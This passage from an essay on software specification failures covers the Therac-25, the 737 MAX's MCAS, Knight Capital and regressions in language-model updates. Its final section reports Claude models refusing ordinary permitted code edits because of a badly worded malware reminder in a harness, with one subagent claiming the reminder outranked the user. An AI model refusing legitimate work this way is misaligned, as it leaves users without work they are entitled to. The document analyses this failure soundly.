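AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines that could run without one. Both new machines kept the older machines' *hardware interlocks*, devices that physically prevent the beam from turning on in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. It left out some of these interlocks and relied more on software for safety. That software included routines from the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

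On March 21, 1986, an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She changed the entry to "e" and quickly confirmed the other values, and the screen showed them as verified. Leveson and Turner explain that two tasks in the program used the entry separately. One had already selected the operating values for X-rays and did not recheck the entry. The other moved a turntable, which places equipment in the beam's path, to the electron position. The program apparently had no check that the two agreed.

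The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated a dose far below the prescribed one. It often paused without harming anyone, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose for a second patient at the same center. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then worked out that the overdose happened only when someone edited the entry as fast as an experienced operator does.

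The Therac-25 malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. It is hard to show that the software violated its specification, because AECL had apparently written very little down. But any acceptable specification would require the machine to deliver the treatment displayed as verified on its screen.

After the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same error in a Therac-20 that his center used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran without trouble for months. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, and some of those edits triggered the error. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

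This suggests testing a reused part by how it behaves in its old setting. Ariane 4 was still flying with practically the same guidance software when Ariane 5 exploded, and Ariane 4's horizontal bias stayed within the limit. The Therac software went wrong in the old machine too. By this test, the Therac software was broken, but the conversion in Ariane's guidance unit was not.

### What a clean record shows about reused software

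The Therac-25 fits the mismatch pattern only in the trust that people placed in it. Let *e* be the share of treatments in which the software makes a dangerous error and *b* the share of those errors that the hardware blocks. The share of treatments that end in an overdose is then

h = e(1 − b)

If the interlocks block every error, b is 1 and h is zero whatever the value of e. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error in one treatment out of 10,000. Perfect interlocks would prevent every overdose, but without them the same software would cause one overdose in 10,000 treatments. The absence of injuries on the Therac-20 therefore wasn't evidence about its software. The blown fuses were, but nobody connected them with a programming error until Borger's investigation.

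The evidence doesn't quite support the claim that AECL removed the interlocks because the earlier machines had a good record. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 used any routines from the Therac-20. They could not get detailed information about how the company developed its software, and Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place. But the company clearly trusted the software. It left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because, it said, testing and field use had reduced them. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

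The hospitals' false beliefs are better documented. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. As Leveson and Turner recount, AECL changed the way the machine read the switches and told hospitals that this had made it safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment. The staff had AECL's letter about the improvement and did not believe that the machine could have caused the injury, so they examined the patient's heating pad instead. AECL then assured them that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff's false deployment assumption, that the machine could not cause such an injury, came from its manufacturer.

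Correcting the error Hager found did not make the machine safe. A different software error caused another overdose in Yakima in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's eventual changes included a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong, and an independent sensor for the turntable. These changes raise b in the formula without changing e, so they also protect patients against errors that nobody has found yet.

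Leveson and Turner conclude that heavy use elsewhere does not make a module safe. They think rewriting the whole program may often be safer than reusing parts of it. Ariane's engineers, however, reasonably worried that any change to working code could introduce a new error. Le Lann replies that error-free software is of little use if it does not do what the new system needs. Checking the old assumptions against the new setting usually takes less work than rewriting everything, and on Ariane 5 a single comparison of the rocket's trajectory with the range of the horizontal bias would have been enough.

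### What each view explains in these cases

The integration view explains why so much testing of Ariane 5 found nothing. The supplier tested the guidance unit without the trajectory, and other engineers tested the trajectory without the unit, so neither could find the conflict between them. The view does less to explain why nobody acted on two omissions, the trajectory and the software's limits, that a reader could have found in one document. For the Therac-25, it explains why the same error blew fuses in Chicago but killed patients in Tyler. But the view does not fit the Therac software itself, which would not have met any acceptable specification.

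On the specification view, those two omissions are what went wrong with Ariane 5, and the board's wording supports this. But the view doesn't explain why capable engineers at several companies agreed to leave the trajectory out. Its supporters also disagree about which specification was defective. Jézéquel and Meyer point to the module's, and Le Lann to the requirements for the whole rocket. A better specification for the Therac-25 might have required an independent check on the dose, which the later repairs provided, but the editing error would still have been a fault in the software.

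The alignment view barely applies to either case. Ariane's guidance unit detected the overflow, but it could not tell a broken processor from a fast rocket, and its only available response was to shut down. The Therac-25 did not detect the overdose, because the radiation was so intense that it saturated the chambers that measured it, and they indicated a low dose. The manufacturer, AECL, did have evidence but disregarded it. After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, the company's engineers called back to say that this was not possible.

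## Who had to know that the part had changed? The 737 MAX and Knight Capital

Ariane 5 flew with practically the same guidance unit as its predecessor. When somebody does change a part, others may keep relying on what it used to do, and it is harder to say who should prevent that. It could be whoever makes the change, since nobody else may know about it, or whoever relies on the part, since the person making the change may not know what others depend on.

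Boeing made a flight-control function on the 737 MAX more powerful, but its safety assessment still covered the weaker version, and the pilots' manual did not describe the function. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital made the opposite mistake, believing that all their servers were running new software when one was still running the old.

### How MCAS gained authority

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the first MAX crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), Boeing realized early on that the larger engines would probably spoil some of the handling qualities that the rules require, such as how hard a pilot has to pull in a tight maneuver. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer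 that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicates a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

According to KNKT, Boeing also added MCAS because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous generation, the 737 NG, that NG pilots could fly it without simulator training.

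Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In late 2012, the company tested unwanted activations in a simulator and rated the hazard "major", above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Test flights later showed that the plane handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, with a limit of 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit stayed about the same, at 0.65 degrees.

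MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second. Assuming the same rate for both versions, we can calculate the effect of a single unwanted activation if the pilots did nothing.

| | Original limit (0.6 degrees) | Revised low-speed limit (2.5 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until MCAS stops by itself | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after four seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| Movement after ten seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

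In the original version, the stabilizer moved about the same amount whether the pilots took four seconds or ten to respond to one activation. In the revised version, a crew that took ten seconds would have more than twice as much movement to undo as a crew that took four, so an assumption about pilots' reactions that had hardly mattered before became important.

Boeing had a reason to treat the change as harmless. The same stabilizer movement has a stronger effect at high speed, and simulator pilots had rated the high-speed case as more severe. Engineers therefore regarded high speed as the critical case, and that case had barely changed.

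### Documents that described the earlier version

After the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification of the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) shows how far the paperwork had fallen behind changes to the software. Revision C of Boeing's software requirements covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

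| Document | What it covered when the FAA certified the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the MCAS software | High and low speeds (Revision E) |
| System safety assessment | High speeds only (Revision C) |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | No description of the extension to low speeds |
| Pilots' operating manual | No description of how MCAS worked |

KNKT reports that Boeing reconsidered its hazard ratings in 2016, partly in a simulator and partly by engineering analysis, and left them unchanged. The committee's account of the simulator work is inconsistent. In one place it reports that Boeing evaluated an unwanted low-speed activation up to the maximum and rated it "minor", but in another it concludes that nobody ever simulated the full 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk or safety analysis of any version after Revision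 C.

Because the hazard was rated "major", Boeing's procedures did not call for two further analyses that applied only to hazards rated "hazardous" or "catastrophic". One examines how each component might fail, and the other works backward from an accident to its possible causes. KNKT thinks the first could have exposed a weakness in MCAS, which acted on the reading of just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

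For some flight conditions outside the normal range, Boeing did rate an MCAS failure "hazardous", and so had to show that its probability was no higher than one in 10 million. The safety assessment assumed that the aircraft would be in such conditions only one time in 1,000. A failure rate of one in 10,000 was then good enough for the system itself:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice, because the figure of one in 1,000 came from guidance for choosing test flights. The figure is a statement about the environment (K in the formula K, S ⊢ R), and it allowed the part to fail 1,000 times as often.

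The FAA was badly placed to notice any of this. Many of the certification documents were revisions of documents for the 737 NG, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several. The hazard assessment reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The FAA had also handed much of the approval work to a unit inside Boeing, including safety documents related to MCAS that it had first kept. That unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA had briefings on MCAS, but the reviewers could not establish what the briefings contained. The reviewers believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

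### What Boeing assumed about pilots

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction, commonly one second to recognize it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this instruction as a fact about ordinary pilots. On the MAX, Boeing reasoned that in four seconds the stabilizer would move only

4 s × 0.27 degrees/s = 1.08 degrees

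which a pilot could easily overcome. The reviewers could find no study that supported the four seconds. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for malfunctions that the pilots expected. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight knows neither. The three-second figure also went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

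Boeing also considered repeated MCAS activations and decided they were no worse than a single one. It assumed that after each activation the pilots would use the electric trim switches to return the stabilizer to where it had been. The conclusion follows if the pilots reverse the whole movement each time. But suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse only two. After five activations the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of place, even though the pilots have responded every time. KNKT notes that using the electric trim also reset MCAS, which could then activate again after five seconds.

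The simulator tests left out most of what a crew would face. Boeing moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that might cause MCAS to move it. A false reading also sets off alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, as well as the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots would have to notice the moving stabilizer amid these distractions.

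For the MAX, Boeing reused assumptions from earlier 737s about how crews would handle a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally checking them. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS had made some of these assumptions invalid, because a false reading that used to produce confusing warnings could now also push the nose down. This could happen without any change to the sensors or alerts, because Boeing had connected the sensors to MCAS.

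### What the pilots were told

Boeing removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' operating manual in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. No formal procedure required the specialists in certification, operations and human factors to agree. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS. FAA guidance also let Boeing put most operating procedures in the operating manual rather than the one the FAA approves.

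Boeing expected pilots to respond to an MCAS failure by recognizing a "runaway stabilizer" and following a procedure that NG pilots learn by heart. KNKT considered this assumption inappropriate. Transition training for the MAX did not repeat the procedure, and nothing in the cockpit directly linked the nose-down movement to the procedure. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the second flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

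### The crashes, and what malfunctioned

Both 737 MAX crashes began with a false sensor reading, so the case isn't purely one of correct behavior. On October 28, 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian finding that a Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the sensor. Xtra disputed related findings by the FAA and denied that they showed it was responsible for the accident. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, could not establish that the engineers had carried it out successfully. The photographs they supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

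On the next flight, to Jakarta, the false reading activated MCAS. The crew switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the conflicting airspeeds and altitudes but did not mention the stick shaker or switching off the electric trim. The next crew therefore took over the aircraft without knowing that switching off the trim had stopped the nose-down movement.

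The following morning, October 29, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. KNKT found that the captain began pulling back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but MCAS kept moving the stabilizer for ten seconds before he used the electric trim. The second time, he used it after eight seconds. MCAS kept activating, and the first officer, who later took over the controls, did not trim enough to counter it. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short two-handed pull. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

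On November 7 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling crews to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure under certain conditions. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian report, the left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right showed 15.3, and the computer commanded the nose down four times. The crew followed the procedure as far as switching off the electric trim, but then could not trim by hand.

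The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the hand wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabilizer moves further out of position. Pilots who have to resort to the wheel need to act early or use the electric trim first. Pilots therefore had to be told what to do, but instructions did not make up for the design.

It is also debatable whether MCAS itself met its specification. It responded to a high reading as Boeing had programmed it to, but the staff of a US congressional committee concluded that it did not meet its design requirements. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading.

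### Knight Capital: a change that had not happened

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong there in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router, SMARS, took each "parent" order from a customer and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent.

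The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new router code for it. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To switch on the new code, programmers reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg had also changed since anyone last used it. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

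From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight, so the flag now had a different meaning on that server than on the other seven. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

| Server | What "yes" switched on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven servers with the new code | The new program for small investors | The router handled the orders correctly |
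| Eighth server | Power Peg | The router kept sending child orders without stopping |
| The first seven, after staff removed the new code | Power Peg | More orders set off the same failure |

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, triggered 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

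Once the market opened, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders had been filled but had no way to send that information to the router. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

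The last row of the table resulted from an attempted repair. While the router continued to trade, Knight's technicians looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting is normally a sensible response to a bad update, but here it made things worse because incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the earlier version. The technicians' process model was wrong in the same way as before. They thought the new code was causing the trouble, which actually came from a server that didn't have it.

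Knight is a mixed case too. The new code worked, but Power Peg no longer did what its designers had intended, because its counter had been broken since 2005. The mismatch in 2012 exposed that defect. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would presumably have stopped after filling each order, and the missed installation might have done little harm.

Boeing's safety assessment described an older version of MCAS than the one on the aircraft, so somebody had to compare the documents with a change that engineers knew they had made. Knight's staff thought the eighth server had newer software than it did. Comparing documents would not have helped at Knight, because they would have shown the change as complete, so somebody had to look at the servers.

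### How investigators divided responsibility

KNKT declined to name a main cause. Investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said that nine things had contributed and that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, Malaysiakini reported. KNKT made recommendations to Lion Air, its maintenance company, the air traffic service, the repair shop, Boeing and both countries' regulators. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, it asked Boeing, among other things, to design for a wider range of pilots, and Lion Air to keep its manuals up to date.

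In the United States, investigators concentrated on Boeing and the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The report took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

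The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that compliance does not guarantee safety, although it questioned whether the MAX had complied with several rules. It addressed its recommendations to the FAA, which had commissioned the review. These investigations had different purposes, so their lists of responsible parties don't necessarily contradict one another. KNKT, for example, said it did not intend to assign blame or liability.

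The SEC held Knight responsible as a firm, and its order focuses on missing controls rather than on the technician who forgot a server. Knight had no automatic way to stop its router when the firm's total positions became too large. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. In the SEC's view, Knight could have prevented the loss by having a second person check the installation, by acting on the emails, or by retesting Power Peg in 2005.

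Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking more generally whether its systems could send mistaken orders or rely on stale data. Barrett and colleagues warn against this kind of narrow fix in AI.

### The one who changes or the one who relies?

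There is a strong case for holding whoever made the change responsible on the MAX. Pilots could not have reconsidered their beliefs about a function they had never heard of. Boeing could have told every airline about MCAS; otherwise, each airline would have had to discover it for itself. Boeing also held most of the assumptions that failed, including the four seconds, the full retrimming and the experience on the 737 NG. It relied on the pilots as much as they relied on the aircraft, so under either principle it had to check whether those assumptions suited the new MCAS.

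The weakness of this answer is that the person who makes a change usually decides whether it is important enough to mention. US rules for modified aircraft require a manufacturer to reassess the areas it changes and the areas affected by the change, but not the rest, so somebody has to decide which areas are affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process was effective for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it, and they did not think extending it to low speeds required a new safety assessment. They may have been the wrong people to make that judgment, even if they were sincere.

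Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as similar to the NG. When the FAA raised concerns that many small differences might together require more training, Boeing replied that the guidance did not require counting the differences together and that its earlier modified aircraft set no precedent for doing so. The FAA accepted this in January 2016.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended giving the FAA's training evaluators every difference between related aircraft, whether or not the engineers thought it mattered for safety. The people who rely on the part would then decide what matters to them. However, they might receive more information than they could handle. The MAX certification had already produced many long documents for an office with 24 engineers, and a complete list of differences could leave readers just as unaware of a system like MCAS as an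 incomplete one. The list would help only if its recipients had the time and expertise to compare it with their assumptions.

Knight's failure also shows that an announcement can be wrong. Its programmers knew about the change and could have told everyone that the new code was in place, but one of the eight servers didn't have it. People who depend on a change need evidence that it has happened, preferably from the machine itself. They also need a check that works even if they are wrong about the machine. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed the problem whichever version was running, even if nobody checking knew about the flag.

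A duty to check makes sense only for people who can check. Lion Air's engineers could test a sensor on the ground, and the earlier captain could report what had happened in the air. But the pilots of flight 610 could hardly be expected to work out an undocumented function from a shaking control column and a moving trim wheel. In the invoice example, the company would share the duty to check because it could count held duplicates even in months when the developer had announced no change.

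### Changes in the rules

After the MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2019 that safety assessments take account of all the alerts a crew might face at once, rather than assume an immediate and correct response to a single malfunction. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command works and how it can fail. This makes disclosure the duty of the company that changes the system and removes some of the discretion Boeing had. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records an independent panel's review of the redesigned MCAS.

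The SEC had already adopted the rule most relevant to Knight's case, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls to block orders that are mistaken or exceed set financial limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software. In 2014, the SEC adopted a broader regulation on how exchanges and certain other market institutions test and change their systems, but it does not cover brokers in general.

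The market access rule did not lead Knight to check the right things. In 2011 its compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight satisfied the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The rule required it to state that the controls and procedures themselves complied, and the chief executive, who had not noticed the drafting error, believed that it did.

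## Is behavior that nobody promised part of the specification? Updates to language models

Boeing had written requirements for each version of MCAS, even though other documents became outdated. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a language model. Its developer describes it in general terms and publishes test scores, and customers learn through use how it handles vague requests or missing details. They then build prompts and procedures around what they learn. A new version changes some of that behavior, and customers and developers can disagree about whether the customers were entitled to the old behavior.

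### Hyrum's law

Software engineers know the problem as *Hyrum's law*, after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google. According to the law, once an interface has enough users, every behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not it is documented. If a function happens to return names in alphabetical order, somebody will write a program that needs them in that order. The designers of the programming language Go deliberately vary the order in which a program goes through the entries of a *map*, a kind of lookup table, so that nobody can rely on it.

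Some arithmetic shows why the number of users matters. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 depends on some habit of a model, and the model has 100,000 customers. We would expect ten of them to depend on it. If they choose independently, the probability that none does is

(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. The developer of a popular model can therefore change hardly anything without disrupting somebody's work.

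Some people argue that observable behavior is the real specification, because users have built on it. Others argue that only documented behavior can count, because otherwise developers could never change anything. Liskov and Wing's rule for replacements supports the second view, but applying it requires a more precise specification than a language model has.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the malware reminder

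When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it told customers the model was substantially better at following instructions. The new model took instructions literally, whereas earlier models had read them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic warned that old prompts could now produce unexpected results, and advised users to adjust them along with their *harnesses*, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. In the same announcement, it called the model a "direct upgrade" to Opus 4.6.

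Anthropic also makes a harness, Claude Code, in which Claude reads and edits programmers' files. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post from 2026, describes a reminder, hidden from users, that Claude Code attached to every file the model read. The reminder included an instruction to consider whether the file was malware and the sentence "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." A human reader would assume that the ban applied only to malware, but the sentence did not state that condition.

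| File | If the ban covers only malware | If the ban covers every file |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Refuse to edit | Refuse to edit |
| Ordinary code | Edit | **Refuse to edit** |

The two readings differ only for ordinary code, so a test using only malware could not show which one a model had adopted. In practice, almost all the files are ordinary code. Rentier Digital cites a user who intercepted Claude Code's traffic for 32 days and counted 10,040 reminders, none for malware.

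The best-known report is issue 49363 on GitHub, where users report problems with Claude Code. A programmer had assigned one set of code changes to five *subagents*, separate instances of the model that each do part of a job. All five had the same model, harness and prompt. Two finished the work. The other three read their files but refused to edit them, and one wrote that reminders from the harness outranked the user's instructions.

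According to Rentier Digital, the reminder had always been badly worded and worked only because earlier models acted as if the missing condition were there. Anthropic had never promised that they would. If this account is right, Hyrum's law applied within a single company, because Anthropic changed the model while its own harness still relied on the old model's behavior.

### Did literal reading cause the refusals?

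Rentier Digital acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation, but it has some independent support. Bolt, which makes an AI tool for building websites and apps, told its users that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether harmless content was "malicious" or "benign" and then paused or failed to finish. Bolt recommended switching to Opus 4.6 or a Sonnet model while it worked on a fix, which suggests that those models had the problem to a lesser degree or not at all. However, Bolt called the problem a formatting issue in the model's output and did not mention a reminder.

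In another GitHub issue, a user reported that the model had split the reminder into two separate rules, one to analyze the file for malware and one not to modify any code. This matches the literal reading exactly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a model's explanation of its own behavior may not describe what produced it.

The timing counts against the simplest explanation, because some models were already refusing legitimate edits before Opus 4.7 came out, when they supposedly still read instructions loosely. Rentier Digital mentions an earlier issue about the same fault, which somebody had marked as fixed in version 2.1.92 of Claude Code. That fix must have preceded Opus 4.7, since Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the later version 2.1.101 to April 10.

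Other things changed along with the model. Anthropic added a line about brevity to Claude Code's instructions on April 16. arknill, a blogger who compared Anthropic's account with the public list of changes, places that line in version 2.1.111, the version in which the three subagents refused. Opus 4.7 came with new safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. A user cited by Rentier Digital believed that Anthropic had applied them to Opus 4.6 as well, because security work that ran on April 15 failed on April 17 with the same model.

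A literal reading also doesn't explain why two subagents finished the job. Rentier Digital suggests that the order and number of files each one read made the difference. If so, literalness is a tendency that depends on context, not a fixed rule that the new model applies. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the reminder already caused occasional refusals and Opus 4.7 made them more common. Somebody could test this by running both models in the same version of Claude Code on the same files, with and without the reminder.

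Suppose the literal reading did contribute. Supporters of the specification view would blame the missing "if". Rentier Digital proposes putting the condition at the start of the sentence and adding what to do when it isn't met. Supporters of the integration view would point out that the reminder and the model each did what Anthropic wanted until Anthropic combined them.

The alignment view also has a good argument. A coding assistant that is forbidden to improve code has no purpose, and the model knew what the user had asked for. In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the fault, a user of Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, describes an agent that checked a file and concluded it was not malware, but still stopped because of the reminder. That agent had the relevant evidence and a harmless alternative to stopping. However, people who write safety instructions do not want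 a model to relax them whenever they seem pointless, and a model cannot easily tell a badly worded ban from a deliberately broad one. Asking the user might not have helped, because the user had not written the reminder and could not see it.

### A reporting tool that relied on the model's guesses

In the Opus 4.7 case, the model supposedly inferred less than its predecessors. An update can also cause trouble by making a model more forthcoming. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* summarizes an account by a team whose tool turned requests such as "sales for January through March in the Northeast" into database queries. Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management* identifies the original account as a VentureBeat article, *When Claude changed, everything changed*.

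For each request, the model returned a structured record with three fields. One described the report in words, one named the query to run, and one, called "post_body", held filters such as the dates and the region. The team had moved from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then to 4.0 without trouble, and by mid-2025 the tool was producing several hundred reports a month.

After the move to Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes put the filters into the description and left "post_body" empty. The rest of the tool looked for filters only in "post_body", so it ran the query without them. Depending on the database, the user got an error message or a report covering every region and all dates. The unfiltered report is worse than the error because it looks like a normal report.

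Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes asked the user to clarify a request. Asking can be a safeguard when someone is there to answer, as when a model holds a suspicious invoice and asks a clerk about it. In this tool it was a failure, because the designers had assumed that every response would contain a query and the tool had no way to pass a question to anyone.

Going back to Sonnet 4.0 was harder than the team expected. They had connected the tool to new data sources between deploying Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.5. They had tested those connections with Sonnet 4.5, so they had to retest all of them with the old model under time pressure.

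The team blamed its own prompt. The team had explained what each field was for but never stated that the description must not include the contents of the other fields. The earlier models had inferred this from context. The team concluded that its mistake was assuming the model would keep filling such gaps safely.

That verdict may be too generous to the model. If the prompt explained that "post_body" was for the filters, leaving it empty violated the instructions, whatever the model put in the description. A request for a structured record also does not obviously permit the model to reply with a question instead. The team had not used the features that force a model's output into a fixed structure, and those features might have prevented some of the errors. So the case combines an unstated assumption with what looks like an ordinary failure to follow instructions.

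### When the model breaks a stated format

Users have a much simpler complaint when the behavior they need is written down. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated a fault in Pi, a harness for coding agents. To change a file, the model sends a list of edits, each of which must have exactly two fields, the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as "requireUnique", "matchCase" or "oldText2". Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. Older Claude models did not make this mistake.

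Ronacher could not reproduce the fault with a fresh request to edit a file. When he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 got the format wrong about 20 percent of the time, and removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. The edits themselves were correct in the calls he inspected, so the harm was mostly wasted time and money.

The instructions included the format, and the new models violated it. This is a malfunction relative to a written specification, whether or not an unspoken habit also counts as part of the specification. However, a developer does not necessarily guarantee that the model will follow a format that a user writes into a request. By default, the model follows the format because it has learned to. Anthropic also offers a strict mode, which apparently prevents the model from producing a field that the format does not allow, and which eliminated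 the fault in Ronacher's runs.

Ronacher suspects that training is responsible. He could see from Claude Code's program files that it accepts several alternative names for a field, repairs some malformed text and silently discards fields it does not recognize. If Anthropic trained its newer models in a harness that did the same, training would not have penalized an invented field and so would have done little to stop the models from adding one. Ronacher presents this only as a hypothesis, since he cannot see how Anthropic trains its models.

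If he is right, this case also involved a dependence on unpromised behavior, but in the opposite direction. The models' success depended on a tolerance that Claude Code happened to have and Pi did not. Ronacher himself had earlier expected future models to adapt to any reasonable format, given good instructions, because Opus 4.5 handled unfamiliar editing tools so well.

### More accurate models, worse teams

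Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described the underlying problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), before large language models were in wide use. The paper studied people who decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation. These people do well if they learn when the AI is reliable. An update can make the AI more accurate overall and still lower the team's performance, because the AI may make new errors in cases where people have learned to trust it.

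Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as follows, where h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

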